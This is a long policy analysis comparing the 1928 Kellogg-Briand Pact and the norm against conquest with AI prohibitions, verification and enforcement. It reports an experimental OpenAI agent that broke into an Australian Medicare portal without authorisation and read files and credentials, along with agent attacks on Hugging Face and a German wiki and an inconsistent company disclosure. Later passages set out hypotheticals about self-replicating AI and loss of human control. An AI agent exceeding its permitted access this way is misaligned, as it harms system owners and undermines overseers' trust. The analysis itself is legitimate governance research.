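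The counts of conquest suggest less change. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) introduces an essay that says the norm is crumbling but treats the invasion of Ukraine as an outlier, because Russia tried to take a whole country. The version published by Fakti predicts that seizures on that scale will remain rare for now and that small seizures, in places where ownership is unclear, are the greater danger. Altman's data show that small seizures never declined, so a few more would be weak evidence that the norm had broken down.

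Hathaway and Shapiro put more weight on whether violators try to justify themselves. In a Foreign Affairs article of January 2026, quoted in China Daily's *Yale professors* (2026), they write that a system of rules "can survive some hypocrisy, but nihilism will bring it down". The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in the 1986 Nicaragua case that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by invoking an exception to it, even if the defence is bad. Russia invoked such an exception in 2022 when it claimed self-defence. On Venezuela, Völkerrechtsblog sees a "disappearance of justificatory anxiety" among the major powers, and Verfassungsblog's *Hypocrisy Implies a Moral Code* finds a radical break with how earlier American governments argued.

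The American government did offer a justification for the raid, so Hathaway and Shapiro's claim that there was "no pretense" is truer of Greenland. The government called the raid an "enforcement action, not an act of war" (quoted in Small Wars Journal, 2026) and said that it therefore didn't need approval by Congress. That argument concerns the US Constitution more than the Charter, and Kenneth Roth, a former head of Human Rights Watch, called the law-enforcement argument "laughable" in The Express Tribune. Still, it resembles Japan's denial in 1931 that it was fighting a war.

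Judging the rule by its violators' excuses leads to the odd conclusion that the raid on Caracas, which took no land, was worse for the rule than Russia's invasion, which has killed tens of thousands of people a year. The aggressors of the 1930s also justified nearly everything they did, and the order collapsed anyway. Hathaway and Patrick concede that unconvincing justifications wear away the law's legitimacy over time. An excuse shows that a government expects others to care about the rule, but not that the rule restrains anyone.

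The most direct test of a ban on conquest is whether other states recognize conquests, because non-recognition separates the present law from the old one.

| Case | Land taken by force? | Main argument offered | Acceptance by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golan Heights | Yes, 1967 | Defensive war | United States; few if any others |
| Western Sahara | Yes, from 1975 | Historical ties | United States, Israel and growing support |
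| Crimea | Yes, 2014 | Referendum | A handful of states; US negotiators have offered it |
| Four Ukrainian regions | Yes, in part, from 2022 | Self-defence and referendums | Almost none |
| Greenland | No | US security | The parties reaffirm Danish sovereignty |
| Venezuela | No | Law enforcement | Wide criticism, no sanctions on the United States |

By this standard the norm is weakened but still holds, and general recognition of Russia's gains would be the clearest sign that it had collapsed. The essay introduced by RealClearWorld makes the same argument and warns that other powers would then be more tempted to wage wars of conquest.

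A study summarised by the Jerusalem Center, an Israeli policy institute, reports that since 1945 other states have openly accepted conquests as often as they have condemned them, and that they overwhelmingly accepted some, including those of Tibet and South Vietnam. The study concludes that something other than non-recognition must explain why conquest is rare. If that is right, the recognitions of 2019 and 2020 were less of a break with past practice than they seemed, and a deal over Ukraine might encourage fewer imitators than pessimists fear. But many governments had never accepted Tibet or South Vietnam as separate states, whereas Ukraine is a UN member whose borders Russia had recognised by treaty.

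### When the chief sponsor stops upholding the rule

The United States broke the ban on force several times while it was the ban's main defender. Hathaway and Patrick suggest that this leeway may even have helped the rule last, because powerful states could reconcile the rule with their interests. Hathaway dates the erosion to well before Trump, when the United States claimed after 2001 that self-defence covers attacks on armed groups in other countries. Many governments later copied that claim. The recent change is that Washington has itself claimed land and offered to accept a conquest by another country.

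If American power upheld the ban on conquest, withdrawing that power should lead to more conquest. Vanderbilt Law School's *The Prohibition of Annexations is Foundational to the World Order*, which summarises an article by the lawyers Ingrid Brunk and Monica Hakimi, says that US security commitments have historically maintained the prohibition and that Trump's threats now put those commitments at great risk. Less than two years into his second term, it is too early to say whether more seizures will follow. American support was never a guarantee, since Russia took Crimea and launched its full invasion of Ukraine while Washington still opposed conquest.

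Votes at the UN are a quicker but less reliable measure. In February 2025 the United States joined Russia in opposing a General Assembly resolution that called for Ukraine's territorial integrity. The resolution passed with only 93 votes in favor, compared with 143 for the 2022 resolution on the annexations. Much of that support had disappeared before the United States changed sides. In July 2024 a resolution on Ukraine's nuclear plants, which also demanded a Russian withdrawal, won only 99 votes. Some governments had lost interest or resented Western double standards. Just before the invasion, Kenya's ambassador, Martin Kimani, had condemned both Russian expansionism and "the relentless assault of the powerful" on international norms, in a speech quoted by Vandenbroeck.

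The more serious problem is that nobody can easily outcast the United States, a difficulty Antigua also faced in its gambling dispute. WBUR (2026) reports that many leaders criticised the attack on Venezuela when the Security Council met two days later, but no government imposed penalties comparable to those on Russia. In *A Moment of Peril—and Possibility—to Reimagine the International Legal Order*, Hathaway told Gultasli that states are afraid of Trump's tariffs and that only collective action could answer him. She fears a "reverse norm cascade", in which states stop believing that the rules matter and so stop following them. The modest response to the attack on Venezuela is consistent with that fear, but governments may only have doubted that they could achieve anything.

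Other states can do more without Washington on Ukraine. American diplomats have considered offering Russia a return to the European energy market, but Ziarul de Gardă's Moldovan report *The Economist* (2026) notes that this would go against EU legislation, so the Europeans would have to agree. They can also keep refusing to recognise the annexations whatever the United States does. As in the Baltic case, this could preserve Ukraine's legal claim for decades without returning any land.

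## Which AI prohibitions lack enforcement, and who compares them with the pact?

The pact was legally binding, although it had no inspections or penalties. Governments have put most international prohibitions on AI into declarations and recommendations, which are not binding. The clearest exception is European Union law, which lets regulators fine a company that breaks a ban.

### European bans with fines

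The EU's AI Act of 2024 prohibits several uses of AI. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, lists subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, social scoring (rating people by their conduct), and some kinds of biometric categorisation and live remote identification. The bans took effect in February 2025, and the rules on fines followed that August. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state names authorities to investigate and punish breaches.

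The EU has since added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material to the list, and these apply from 2 December 2026, according to The National Law Review. But the Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, the uses closest to the pact's subject. It also relies on regulators and courts that already had power over companies selling in the EU, and no world body has similar power over states.

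### Recommendations and thresholds

In 2021 the members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI that opposes using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, interviewed by Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, says no other set of principles on ethical AI has such wide support among states. China's government adopted the recommendation although it was already using AI for large-scale surveillance. A recommendation gives other states no legal claim against a government that ignores it.

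The Council of Europe's convention on AI, opened for signature in 2024, binds the states that join. Article 16 only requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each government therefore decides for itself what to prohibit, much as Kellogg had left each nation to judge its own self-defence. The post on the OECD's website overstates the text when it describes the convention as including a moratorium on AI that is incompatible with human rights. The parties report to one another on what they have done, but the convention sets no penalties.

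At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out what levels of risk the most advanced AI systems should not exceed without effective safeguards. Companies made related voluntary commitments.

Some governments distrust limits on AI. Dwan, who helped negotiate the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, told Goldberg that developing countries asked whether talk of safety was a way to deny them the technology. They feared a repeat of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, under which most states renounced nuclear weapons while five kept theirs. Their suspicion resembles the complaint that the pact protected the gains of powers that had already made their conquests.

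### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025, over 50 organisations and more than 200 prominent people, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibitions "with robust enforcement mechanisms". It would be unfair to criticise its signatories for seeking a Kellogg-Briand Pact for AI, since the pact had no enforcement mechanism.

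The call's supporters want more than penalties because, according to the OECD post, fines and prison sentences come after the damage, and no punishment could reverse a permanent loss of human control over AI. Developers would have to prove before releasing a system that it will not cross a red line, just as a nuclear plant's operator must show that an accident is extremely unlikely before switching the plant on.

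The post distinguishes prohibited uses from prohibited behaviours. A ban on using AI to impersonate people restricts the person giving the instructions, while a ban on the behaviour requires a system designed never to claim to be human, even when a user tells it to. Proving compliance with a behavioural ban requires a precise definition. According to the post, self-replication, in which a system copies itself without human approval, is fairly easy to define because the actions are identifiable. "Power-seeking" is harder to define, since a system may gather computing power or information for a harmless task set by its user. Even with a good definition, the post concludes, developers probably could not prove compliance for many systems based on today's large language models.

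The call does not specify the red lines. Some people who worry about AI risk objected that signatories could endorse it while wanting very different rules, and that most of its published examples had no clear threshold. One of its organisers replied that the wording had to come out of negotiations and that naming particular lines would probably have made the statement fail. Levinson and Shotwell could likewise both support the short 1928 treaty because it left out what they disagreed about. But the treaty's text was final, whereas the call is a request for governments to write one.

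By December 2026 governments had not reached the agreement it asked for. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a 30 October article in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr still urged middle-sized powers to establish red lines, looking ahead to an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. By then, more than 30 political leaders had endorsed an international AI agency.

The United States and China, the leaders in AI, had agreed at a summit that September to set up a hotline for AI accidents and emergencies. In *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, Lee thinks emergency channels may be the least that competing governments can agree on. A hotline could keep an accident from escalating, but it doesn't prohibit anything.

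### Nuclear weapons and military AI

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. The Lima statement is probably the closest the two leading AI powers have come to a shared red line. It appeared in the two governments' accounts of a meeting, and no treaty backs it. Neither side can inspect the other's command system. The statement also does not define human control, so a president with five minutes to approve a computer-recommended strike would arguably still be in control.

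Wider declarations on military AI set out principles and contain few outright bans. More than fifty states have endorsed an American-led declaration of 2023 on responsible military use. Its first version called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the final version dropped that call. In September 2024 more than two thousand experts from over 90 countries attended a summit on military AI in Seoul, according to Just Security. About sixty countries endorsed its closing document, which restored the call for human control over nuclear weapons. China did not endorse the document, although Xi agreed with Biden on much the same point about nuclear weapons two months later. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the resulting document, and both the United States and China declined.

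An article in War on the Rocks argues that the phrase "responsible AI" is so open to interpretation that it weakens efforts to reach global consensus. States with opposing ideas of responsibility can all claim to comply. The pact's parties could interpret "self-defence" just as freely, but they had at least agreed on a rule to which it was the exception.

### Autonomous weapons

The longest-running negotiations concern lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human approving each strike. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The laws of war already require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. These rules apply to autonomous weapons,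 but no treaty deals specifically with them.

States have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

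A UN review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on killer robots. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed one, and around 100 countries supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

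A group of government experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people, and to restrict the others.

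In 1928 the great powers accepted a binding ban on war on condition that it had no enforcement. Several of the strongest military powers are now resisting a binding rule on autonomous weapons before the talks have settled what it would prohibit. Leaving out penalties may therefore not be enough to persuade them.

Compliance would also be hard to check. According to an opinion piece in Common Dreams, traditional arms control dealt with things that could largely be seen and counted, such as tanks, aircraft and missiles. An inspector could count drones too, but two identical drones may run different software, and only one may need an operator's decision to fire. According to A News, public information often does not establish how involved humans were in a particular attack.

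### A voluntary accord in Washington

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Common Dreams describes the commitment as non-binding and criticises the lack of a supervisory body. The accord is relevant here only as a national example, because it is an agreement between a government and companies, mainly about how the companies oversee their own work. According to NDTV Profit, Trump called it "morally binding". Borah similarly relied on moral pressure, though he expected it to come from the public.

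| Instrument | Legally binding? | How others can check compliance | Penalty for breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kellogg-Briand Pact | Yes | No procedure | Loss of the pact's protection |
| EU AI Act's bans | Yes, within the EU | National authorities investigate | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, for parties | Parties' reports | None |
| UNESCO recommendation | No | States' own reports | None |
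| US-Chinese nuclear statement | No | No procedure | None |
| Military AI declarations | No | No procedure | None |
| White House Accord | No | External auditor | None |
| Autonomous weapons instrument | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

None of these closely matches the pact, a binding and general ban that nearly every state joined. The Council of Europe convention is binding but lets its parties decide what to ban. The US-Chinese statement sets a fairly clear limit but is not binding. An autonomous weapons treaty could become the closest match if states adopt a binding one without penalties in 2028.

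### Who compares AI bans with the pact?

Few published works compare AI prohibitions with the pact. Lawyers and campaigners who want international rules for AI usually look to treaties with inspectors, courts or agencies. Opinio Juris' *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025) considers the International Criminal Court as a model for enforcing limits on computing power, and notes that earlier proposals for checking compliance drew on nuclear disarmament. A Völkerrechtsblog post begins with China's July 2025 proposal for a world AI organisation and argues that AI needs an institution, as nuclear technology needed the International Atomic Energy Agency. Writers on AI safety forums also often use nuclear non-proliferation as their model.

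Silja Vöneky, an international lawyer at Freiburg, also considers the atomic agency a useful model. In the Sonntagsblatt interview *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky*, she adds the Antarctic Treaty, whose parties agreed to keep the continent demilitarised and allow unannounced inspections of their research stations. She says lawyers can turn almost any agreed red line into fairly watertight rules, with fines or liability for damage, but the political will is missing. The League also lacked political will over Ethiopia.

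Campaigners' draft treaties also include enforcement or verification. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposes banning the development of AI systems above a set amount of computing power and negotiating the creation of an international agency to enforce the ban. *Article I*, from If Anyone Builds It, would forbid the development of artificial superintelligence (AI that far surpasses human abilities) and commit every party to verification. LaForge and Orr suggest that middle powers could make access to their combined markets conditional on safety tests and independent audits, a form of outcasting. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, cite AI companies' own warnings as a reason for urgent international legal efforts.

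The pact is probably absent from this literature partly because of its reputation. Advocates of a strong AI treaty have little reason to cite the best-known weak one, especially since opponents could use the comparison to argue against having a treaty at all.

John Draper's *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (2020) proposes a treaty close in substance to the pact. Draper argues that a superintelligence would be most dangerous in a world where war was still normal. A state might use it to seize global domination, or the superintelligence might wage war on its own. His treaty would formally end declarations of war, try to end existing conflicts, and discourage a pre-emptive attack on a country about to build a superintelligence.

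Draper introduces the idea through the UN Charter and the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under UN control. His opening sections do not mention the 1928 pact. He concedes that the treaty could not deal with non-state groups. It would also face a problem he describes, that states rarely declare war any more but still fight, as Japan and Italy did in the 1930s. His argument is about war involving AI, so it offers little guidance on banning a kind of AI system.

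### Koplow's nuclear version

In *A Nuclear Kellogg-Briand Pact* (2014), David Koplow, a law professor at Georgetown University, works out in detail what a modern version of the pact might look like, though for nuclear weapons. He calls the original "a great success" as a turning point in how people thought about war, if not in how they behaved. He argues that before the pact, people saw war as something like a harsh winter, which they had to endure and nobody had to justify, and that afterwards governments needed a legal reason for it. He wants to change attitudes to nuclear war in the same way.

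His draft treaty copies whole phrases from the 1928 pact but fixes several of their weaknesses. Parties would renounce nuclear war as an instrument of national policy "or for any other reason", which removes the argument that some other purpose is allowed. He drops the words "in their relations with one another", so the promise also protects countries that have not joined. Each nuclear power could reserve the right to answer a nuclear attack in kind, so the treaty is in effect a promise not to use nuclear weapons first. It would forbid threats and training exercises for a first strike and require cuts in arsenals. It also has a withdrawal clause, which the pact lacked.

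The main consequence of a breach in the draft is much the same as in 1928. Once a state uses a nuclear weapon first, its victim may respond with nuclear weapons of its own. Parties must also assist the victim and resist the attacker, but Koplow deliberately does not specify how. He admits that outsiders could not verify compliance with many of the provisions, although satellites could detect large training exercises. The central promise is easier to check because a nuclear explosion would be obvious, though it might be unclear who caused it.

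Koplow (2024) returned to the idea in *Updating Senator Borah*, a lecture at a University of Idaho symposium named after the senator, and added prosecutions and a rule about AI. He wants courts to try both the leaders who order a first nuclear strike and those who carry it out. He suggests the International Criminal Court, or special tribunals where states such as the United States would not accept it. So even one of the pact's warmest defenders does not think renunciation alone is enough.

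In a brief rule about AI, Koplow says that "Nuclear command and control is no place for artificial intelligence", and that the treaty should try to stop nuclear powers from automating their decisions in a crisis. This links the pact directly to a limit on AI, but AI appears only as a possible cause of nuclear war. Koplow does not ask whether a similar treaty could restrain AI development in general. He also does not say how anyone would detect a breach, even though automating a command system, unlike a nuclear explosion, may leave nothing for outsiders to see.

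Koplow would go ahead even if some nuclear powers stayed out, and his draft treaty needs only twenty ratifications to take effect. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, is a recent precedent. It had 68 parties when he wrote, none of them a nuclear power. His rule on AI gained more important support fourteen months after his lecture, when the American and Chinese presidents endorsed a similar principle in Lima, though not in a treaty.

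## Where does the comparison with AI hold, and where does it fail?

Few writers have compared the pact with AI bans, so the conclusions in this section are this report's own, though the sources support the facts behind them. The comparison covers conquest rather than war in general because the strongest argument for the pact concerns conquest. It also covers biological weapons, which states banned in the 1970s without providing for inspections or penalties.

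| | Conquest | Biological weapons | A forbidden AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders see a breach? | Yes, usually within days | Rarely, without an accident or a defector | Sometimes, and possibly months later |
| Can anyone undo it? | The land can go back, but the dead cannot return | Only if every stock comes to light | Depends on whether copies survive |
| How long can the rule take to work? | It took about twenty years | It has not fully worked after fifty | Possibly only a few years |
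| Does the violator need others to accept its gain? | Partly | No | Mostly not, but it may need foreign chips |
| How clear is the forbidden act? | Fairly clear | Depends on its purpose | Varies from one ban to another |
| Who commits it? | States | Mainly states | Companies and states |

### Would anyone see the breach?

An invading army is hard to hide. In 1931 Japan could dispute what to call its operation in Manchuria, but foreign diplomats knew within days that its soldiers were there.

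An incident in Australia in June 2026 took much longer to come to light. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, was testing an experimental model without all the safeguards of its public products. The company had asked it to answer research questions using published statistics, including one about government spending on medicines for skin conditions. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the AI agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, and it read internal files.

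OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, 54 days later. It found the breach only because its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, which led it to search its old records for similar cases. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without that attack. On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and government staff noticed the message the next day. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email.

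The company's account also changed. In its email, it said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, meaning passwords or keys. But in its public statement of 28 September, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of that statement.

Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact of the breach "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records. No international AI ban applied, so the incident is relevant here mainly because of how long detection took. OpenAI had all the agent's records and still took almost eight weeks to find the breach, and the victim never found it. OpenAI then reported the breach itself, but a government running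 a banned system could keep its records secret and say nothing.

Companies do not always report themselves promptly either. OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which its agents had targeted a German wiki, only after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* says company officials had known about it for weeks. OpenAI said the industry did not yet have a clear standard for reporting such cases.

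It may be easier to detect that a powerful AI system is being built than to detect what it does afterwards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) argues that governments could verify limits on training because the most advanced systems need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. An article in IPG-Journal points out that nuclear inspections never covered whole arsenals either. Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia opened only part of their forces to inspection. The article attributes the lack of similar checks on AI more to distrust between governments than to technical problems. These are good reasons to think verification is possible, but an agreement modelled on the pact would not provide for any.

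### A ban that a signatory broke in secret

The Biological Weapons Convention is a closer precedent for hidden AI projects than the pact is. It took effect on 26 March 1975 and bans its parties from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. A party that suspects another of a violation can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto. According to doc.surf's *Biological Weapons Convention*, only Russia has used the complaint procedure, which it did in 2022 to make discredited claims about laboratories in Ukraine.

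The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep a treaty's official records. It broke the convention from the beginning with a large weapons programme, much of it run by Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian enterprise.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (2026) reports that senior officers knew of the accident, but city officials and the Ministry of Defence in Moscow were not told. Western agencies alleged a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

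So even when a secret programme had visible victims, outsiders could not prove what had happened. They learned much more from people who had worked in the programme. According to *Nuclear blindness* (1999), after Kanadjan Alibekov, a senior Biopreparat official, came forward in 1992, the United States and Britain were certain enough the programme was continuing that they openly challenged Russia about it as late as 1993. At the end of the decade, Western experts had still not been able to visit some military facilities.

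The convention's effect is harder to judge. No state today admits to having biological weapons or claims a right to use them, which suggests that the rule has some authority. But this is weak evidence of compliance, because a state with a secret programme would say the same. The United States is not clear evidence of the treaty's effect either, because President Richard Nixon had already ended the country's offensive programme in 1969, as *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025) recounts.

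Governments have still not agreed on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. In November 2024, almost fifty years after the convention took effect, Kazakhstan (2024) proposed an international agency to verify compliance.

### Can anyone undo the breach?

A conqueror can give land back. China regained Manchuria after 14 years, and the Baltic states regained their independence after 51. Nothing could restore the lives and years people had lost, but a legal claim to the land remained useful however long it took to enforce.

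Some breaches of an AI ban would be just as reversible. A government can switch off a social-scoring system and delete its records, and an army can withdraw an autonomous weapon. But a company that publishes a dangerous model cannot recall the copies other people have downloaded, and a nuclear strike ordered by a computer would be immediately irreversible.

*Nuclear blindness* describes a similar problem with biological weapons. In 1999 it was still unclear what had happened to the Soviet seed cultures, the small samples from which a laboratory can grow large stocks of a disease agent. A copy of an AI model is like a seed culture because a single undiscovered one can be enough to start again.

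Scher and colleagues most fear a system that could permanently take power from humanity. Whether anyone can build such a system is disputed, but if they are right about the danger, enforcement after the fact would be useless.

### How long can the rule take to work?

Conquest became rare twenty years after the pact was signed, but AI systems have changed a great deal in much less time. METR, a research organisation that tests these systems, measures the length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. This rose from 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is a roughly 200-fold increase in just under three years, slightly less than the time between the signing of the pact and the invasion of Manchuria.

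METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, found that AI time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later that year, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of about four months for a stricter version of the measure. At that slower rate, time horizons would double ten times, or grow about a thousandfold, in the forty months between the pact's signing and Stimson's refusal to recognise Japan's gains. Over twenty years they would double sixty times, far too many for the trend to be a sensible forecast.

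METR warns that its results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and success on test tasks does not show that a system can do a skilled person's whole job. The trend could also slow down. But Scher and colleagues cite expert forecasts, with median dates between 2028 and 2033, for AI that can automate AI research. If those forecasts are even roughly right, a ban that took as long as the pact would come too late for that technology, though slower progress would give it a better chance.

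A ban on conquest also did not need updating, because seizing territory meant the same thing in 1948 as in 1928. A ban on AI training above a fixed amount of computing would cover less of the danger over time, because better methods let developers build more capable systems with the same amount, so governments would need to keep lowering the limit. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10²⁴ calculations for each training run, and acknowledge that systems trained at that limit could become much more capable before their agreement took effect.

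The twenty-year comparison also has a weakness, because the law began to change within four years of the pact's signing and governments can react faster than that. Australia announced plans for an AI regulator less than two months after its prime minister disclosed the Medicare breach. But announcing plans is much easier than changing the behaviour of the strongest states, which took so long after 1928.

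### Does the violator need others to accept its gain?

The two kinds of ban differ most in how much a violator depends on recognition by other states. A conqueror wants other states to accept that it owns the land it has taken, because part of the land's value depends on their acceptance. An AI system that breaks into foreign networks or plans military operations works equally well whether other governments recognise it, condemn it or do not know that it exists.

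The earlier worked example can be extended to AI, again with invented numbers. The province was worth 100, and attacking it cost 50 and had an 80 per cent chance of success. With the same cost and chance of success, universal refusal deters a violator only if the part of the gain it can use at home is worth less than 62.5, since 0.8 × 62.5 = 50.

Suppose a forbidden AI system is also worth 100 to the state that builds it, but 85 of that comes from the state using it for espionage, military planning and weapons research, and only 15 from selling access abroad. The project costs 50 and has the same chance of success.

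| Invented values | Province | Forbidden AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Value of use at home | 40 | 85 |
| Value that depends on foreigners | 60 | 15 |
| Expected gain if nobody refuses | +30 | +30 |
| Expected gain if all ten states refuse afterwards | −18 | +18 |

Non-recognition by every state makes a conquest unprofitable, but a prohibited AI project would still be well worth doing. Non-recognition would therefore fail to deter the project even if every state took part, which never happened under the pact.

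A state may still depend on others for chips before it has the system. Suppose foreign suppliers refuse to sell them, and smuggled or home-made substitutes raise the cost from 50 to 75. The expected gain is then 0.8 × 85 − 75 = −7, so the project is no longer worthwhile. Scher and colleagues likewise rely on export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. But withholding chips works only until the state has enough of them, whereas a conqueror still needs trade and loans after its army has won.

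The contrast is a matter of degree, since the Soviet Union profited from the Baltic states for half a century even though the United States never recognized their annexation. The amount of value that land loses without accepted title is also assumed in the example, not measured.

However, many AI systems are commercial products whose owners need access to foreign markets. A company that sells software for impersonating people loses most of its profit if large markets shut it out, which is why the European Union's fines are a serious threat. Outcasting could therefore work against prohibited commercial products. It is weakest against secret military and intelligence uses, which are also the hardest to detect.

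### How clear is the forbidden act?

Conquest has become a fairly clear idea, but the pact's own terms left much more room for dispute. It is therefore unfair to compare today's vague AI proposals with a ban on conquest that has been in use for almost a century.

The article in IPG-Journal similarly argues that the red lines for nuclear weapons are also unclear, citing the long dispute over how much uranium Iran may enrich. But it still describes the lack of agreement on which AI technologies and uses are unacceptable as the biggest problem.

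Biological weapons show how hard it is to ban something with peaceful uses. According to the ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention*, the convention does not define the prohibited items, so whether work is banned often depends on its purpose. *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union* (2023) describes Soviet scientists who made anthrax vaccine strains resistant to antibiotics, so that doctors could give patients the vaccine and antibiotics together. The same knowledge could help make a weapon that resists treatment. An inspector who found a resistant strain would still have to find out why the laboratory made it.

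Parts of the Australian incident were also unclear. OpenAI's agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health agency's reporting system. The company said it was unsure how accessible the information should have been, because that depended on the agency's rules. Marles had earlier said the agents' contacts with sites other than Medicare appeared "entirely normal".

A numerical limit, such as 10²⁴ calculations per training run, avoids arguments about purpose. But Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training produces a particularly dangerous system, so a developer could build a dangerous system within the limit or a harmless one above it. Conquest is easy to identify and is itself the harm, whereas with AI, governments may have to choose between a clear rule and one that closely matches the danger.

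### States and companies

The pact bound the states that controlled the armies. Many of the most advanced AI systems belong to private companies, so a treaty would restrain those companies only if governments turned its rules into national law. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar arrangement. Article IV, as summarised in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Biological Weapons Convention*, requires each party to prohibit and prevent the development of biological weapons anywhere under its control.

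Companies are easier to punish than great powers. A court can fine them, and a government can send inspectors to their offices without risking a war. Their employees can talk to journalists, as OpenAI employees did about the German wiki. Australia's government has accepted 18 recommendations since the Medicare breach, including a possible offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches, which they now disclose at their own discretion.

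But this advantage depends on the government of the country where a company is based. Australia can restrict OpenAI's sales in Australia, but it cannot inspect a data centre in the United States without American help. A government that wants a forbidden system can also protect the company building it or hide its own project inside one, as the Soviet Union did with Biopreparat, which appeared to be civilian.

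### A suspected breach, step by step

Suppose that nearly every state joins a treaty against developing or running AI systems that copy themselves to other computers without human authorisation. Like the pact, it is binding but has no inspectors, no penalties and no body to judge disputes. A violator loses the benefits of the treaty.

A security company then finds copies of an unknown AI system on rented servers in three countries. Payments for the servers lead to a research institute in state A. State A may be breaking the treaty, but the institute may also have had an accident, criminals may have stolen its model, or another state may have planted the evidence.

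Suppose other governments had thought there was a 20 per cent chance that A was running a forbidden programme. They think such a discovery is 60 per cent likely if A is guilty and 10 per cent likely if it is not. The chance that A is guilty and the copies appear is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and the chance that A is innocent and they appear is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. After the discovery, the chance of guilt is 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.08), or 60 per cent. A 60 per cent chance justifies serious questions, but many governments would hesitate to damage their trade over it.

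A answers that an engineer authorised the system to use outside computers as part of a test. This may be true, because the treaty does not specify whether one general permission covers every later copy. Governments in the 1930s relied on similar ambiguity in the words "war" and "self-defence".

The other governments then ask to see the institute's records, and A refuses. A guilty state would certainly refuse, but suppose an innocent one would also refuse 80 per cent of the time to protect commercial and military secrets. A's refusal then raises the chance that it is guilty only from 60 to 65 per cent. If the treaty had required access, so that only 10 per cent of innocent states refused, the same refusal would raise that chance to 94 per cent.

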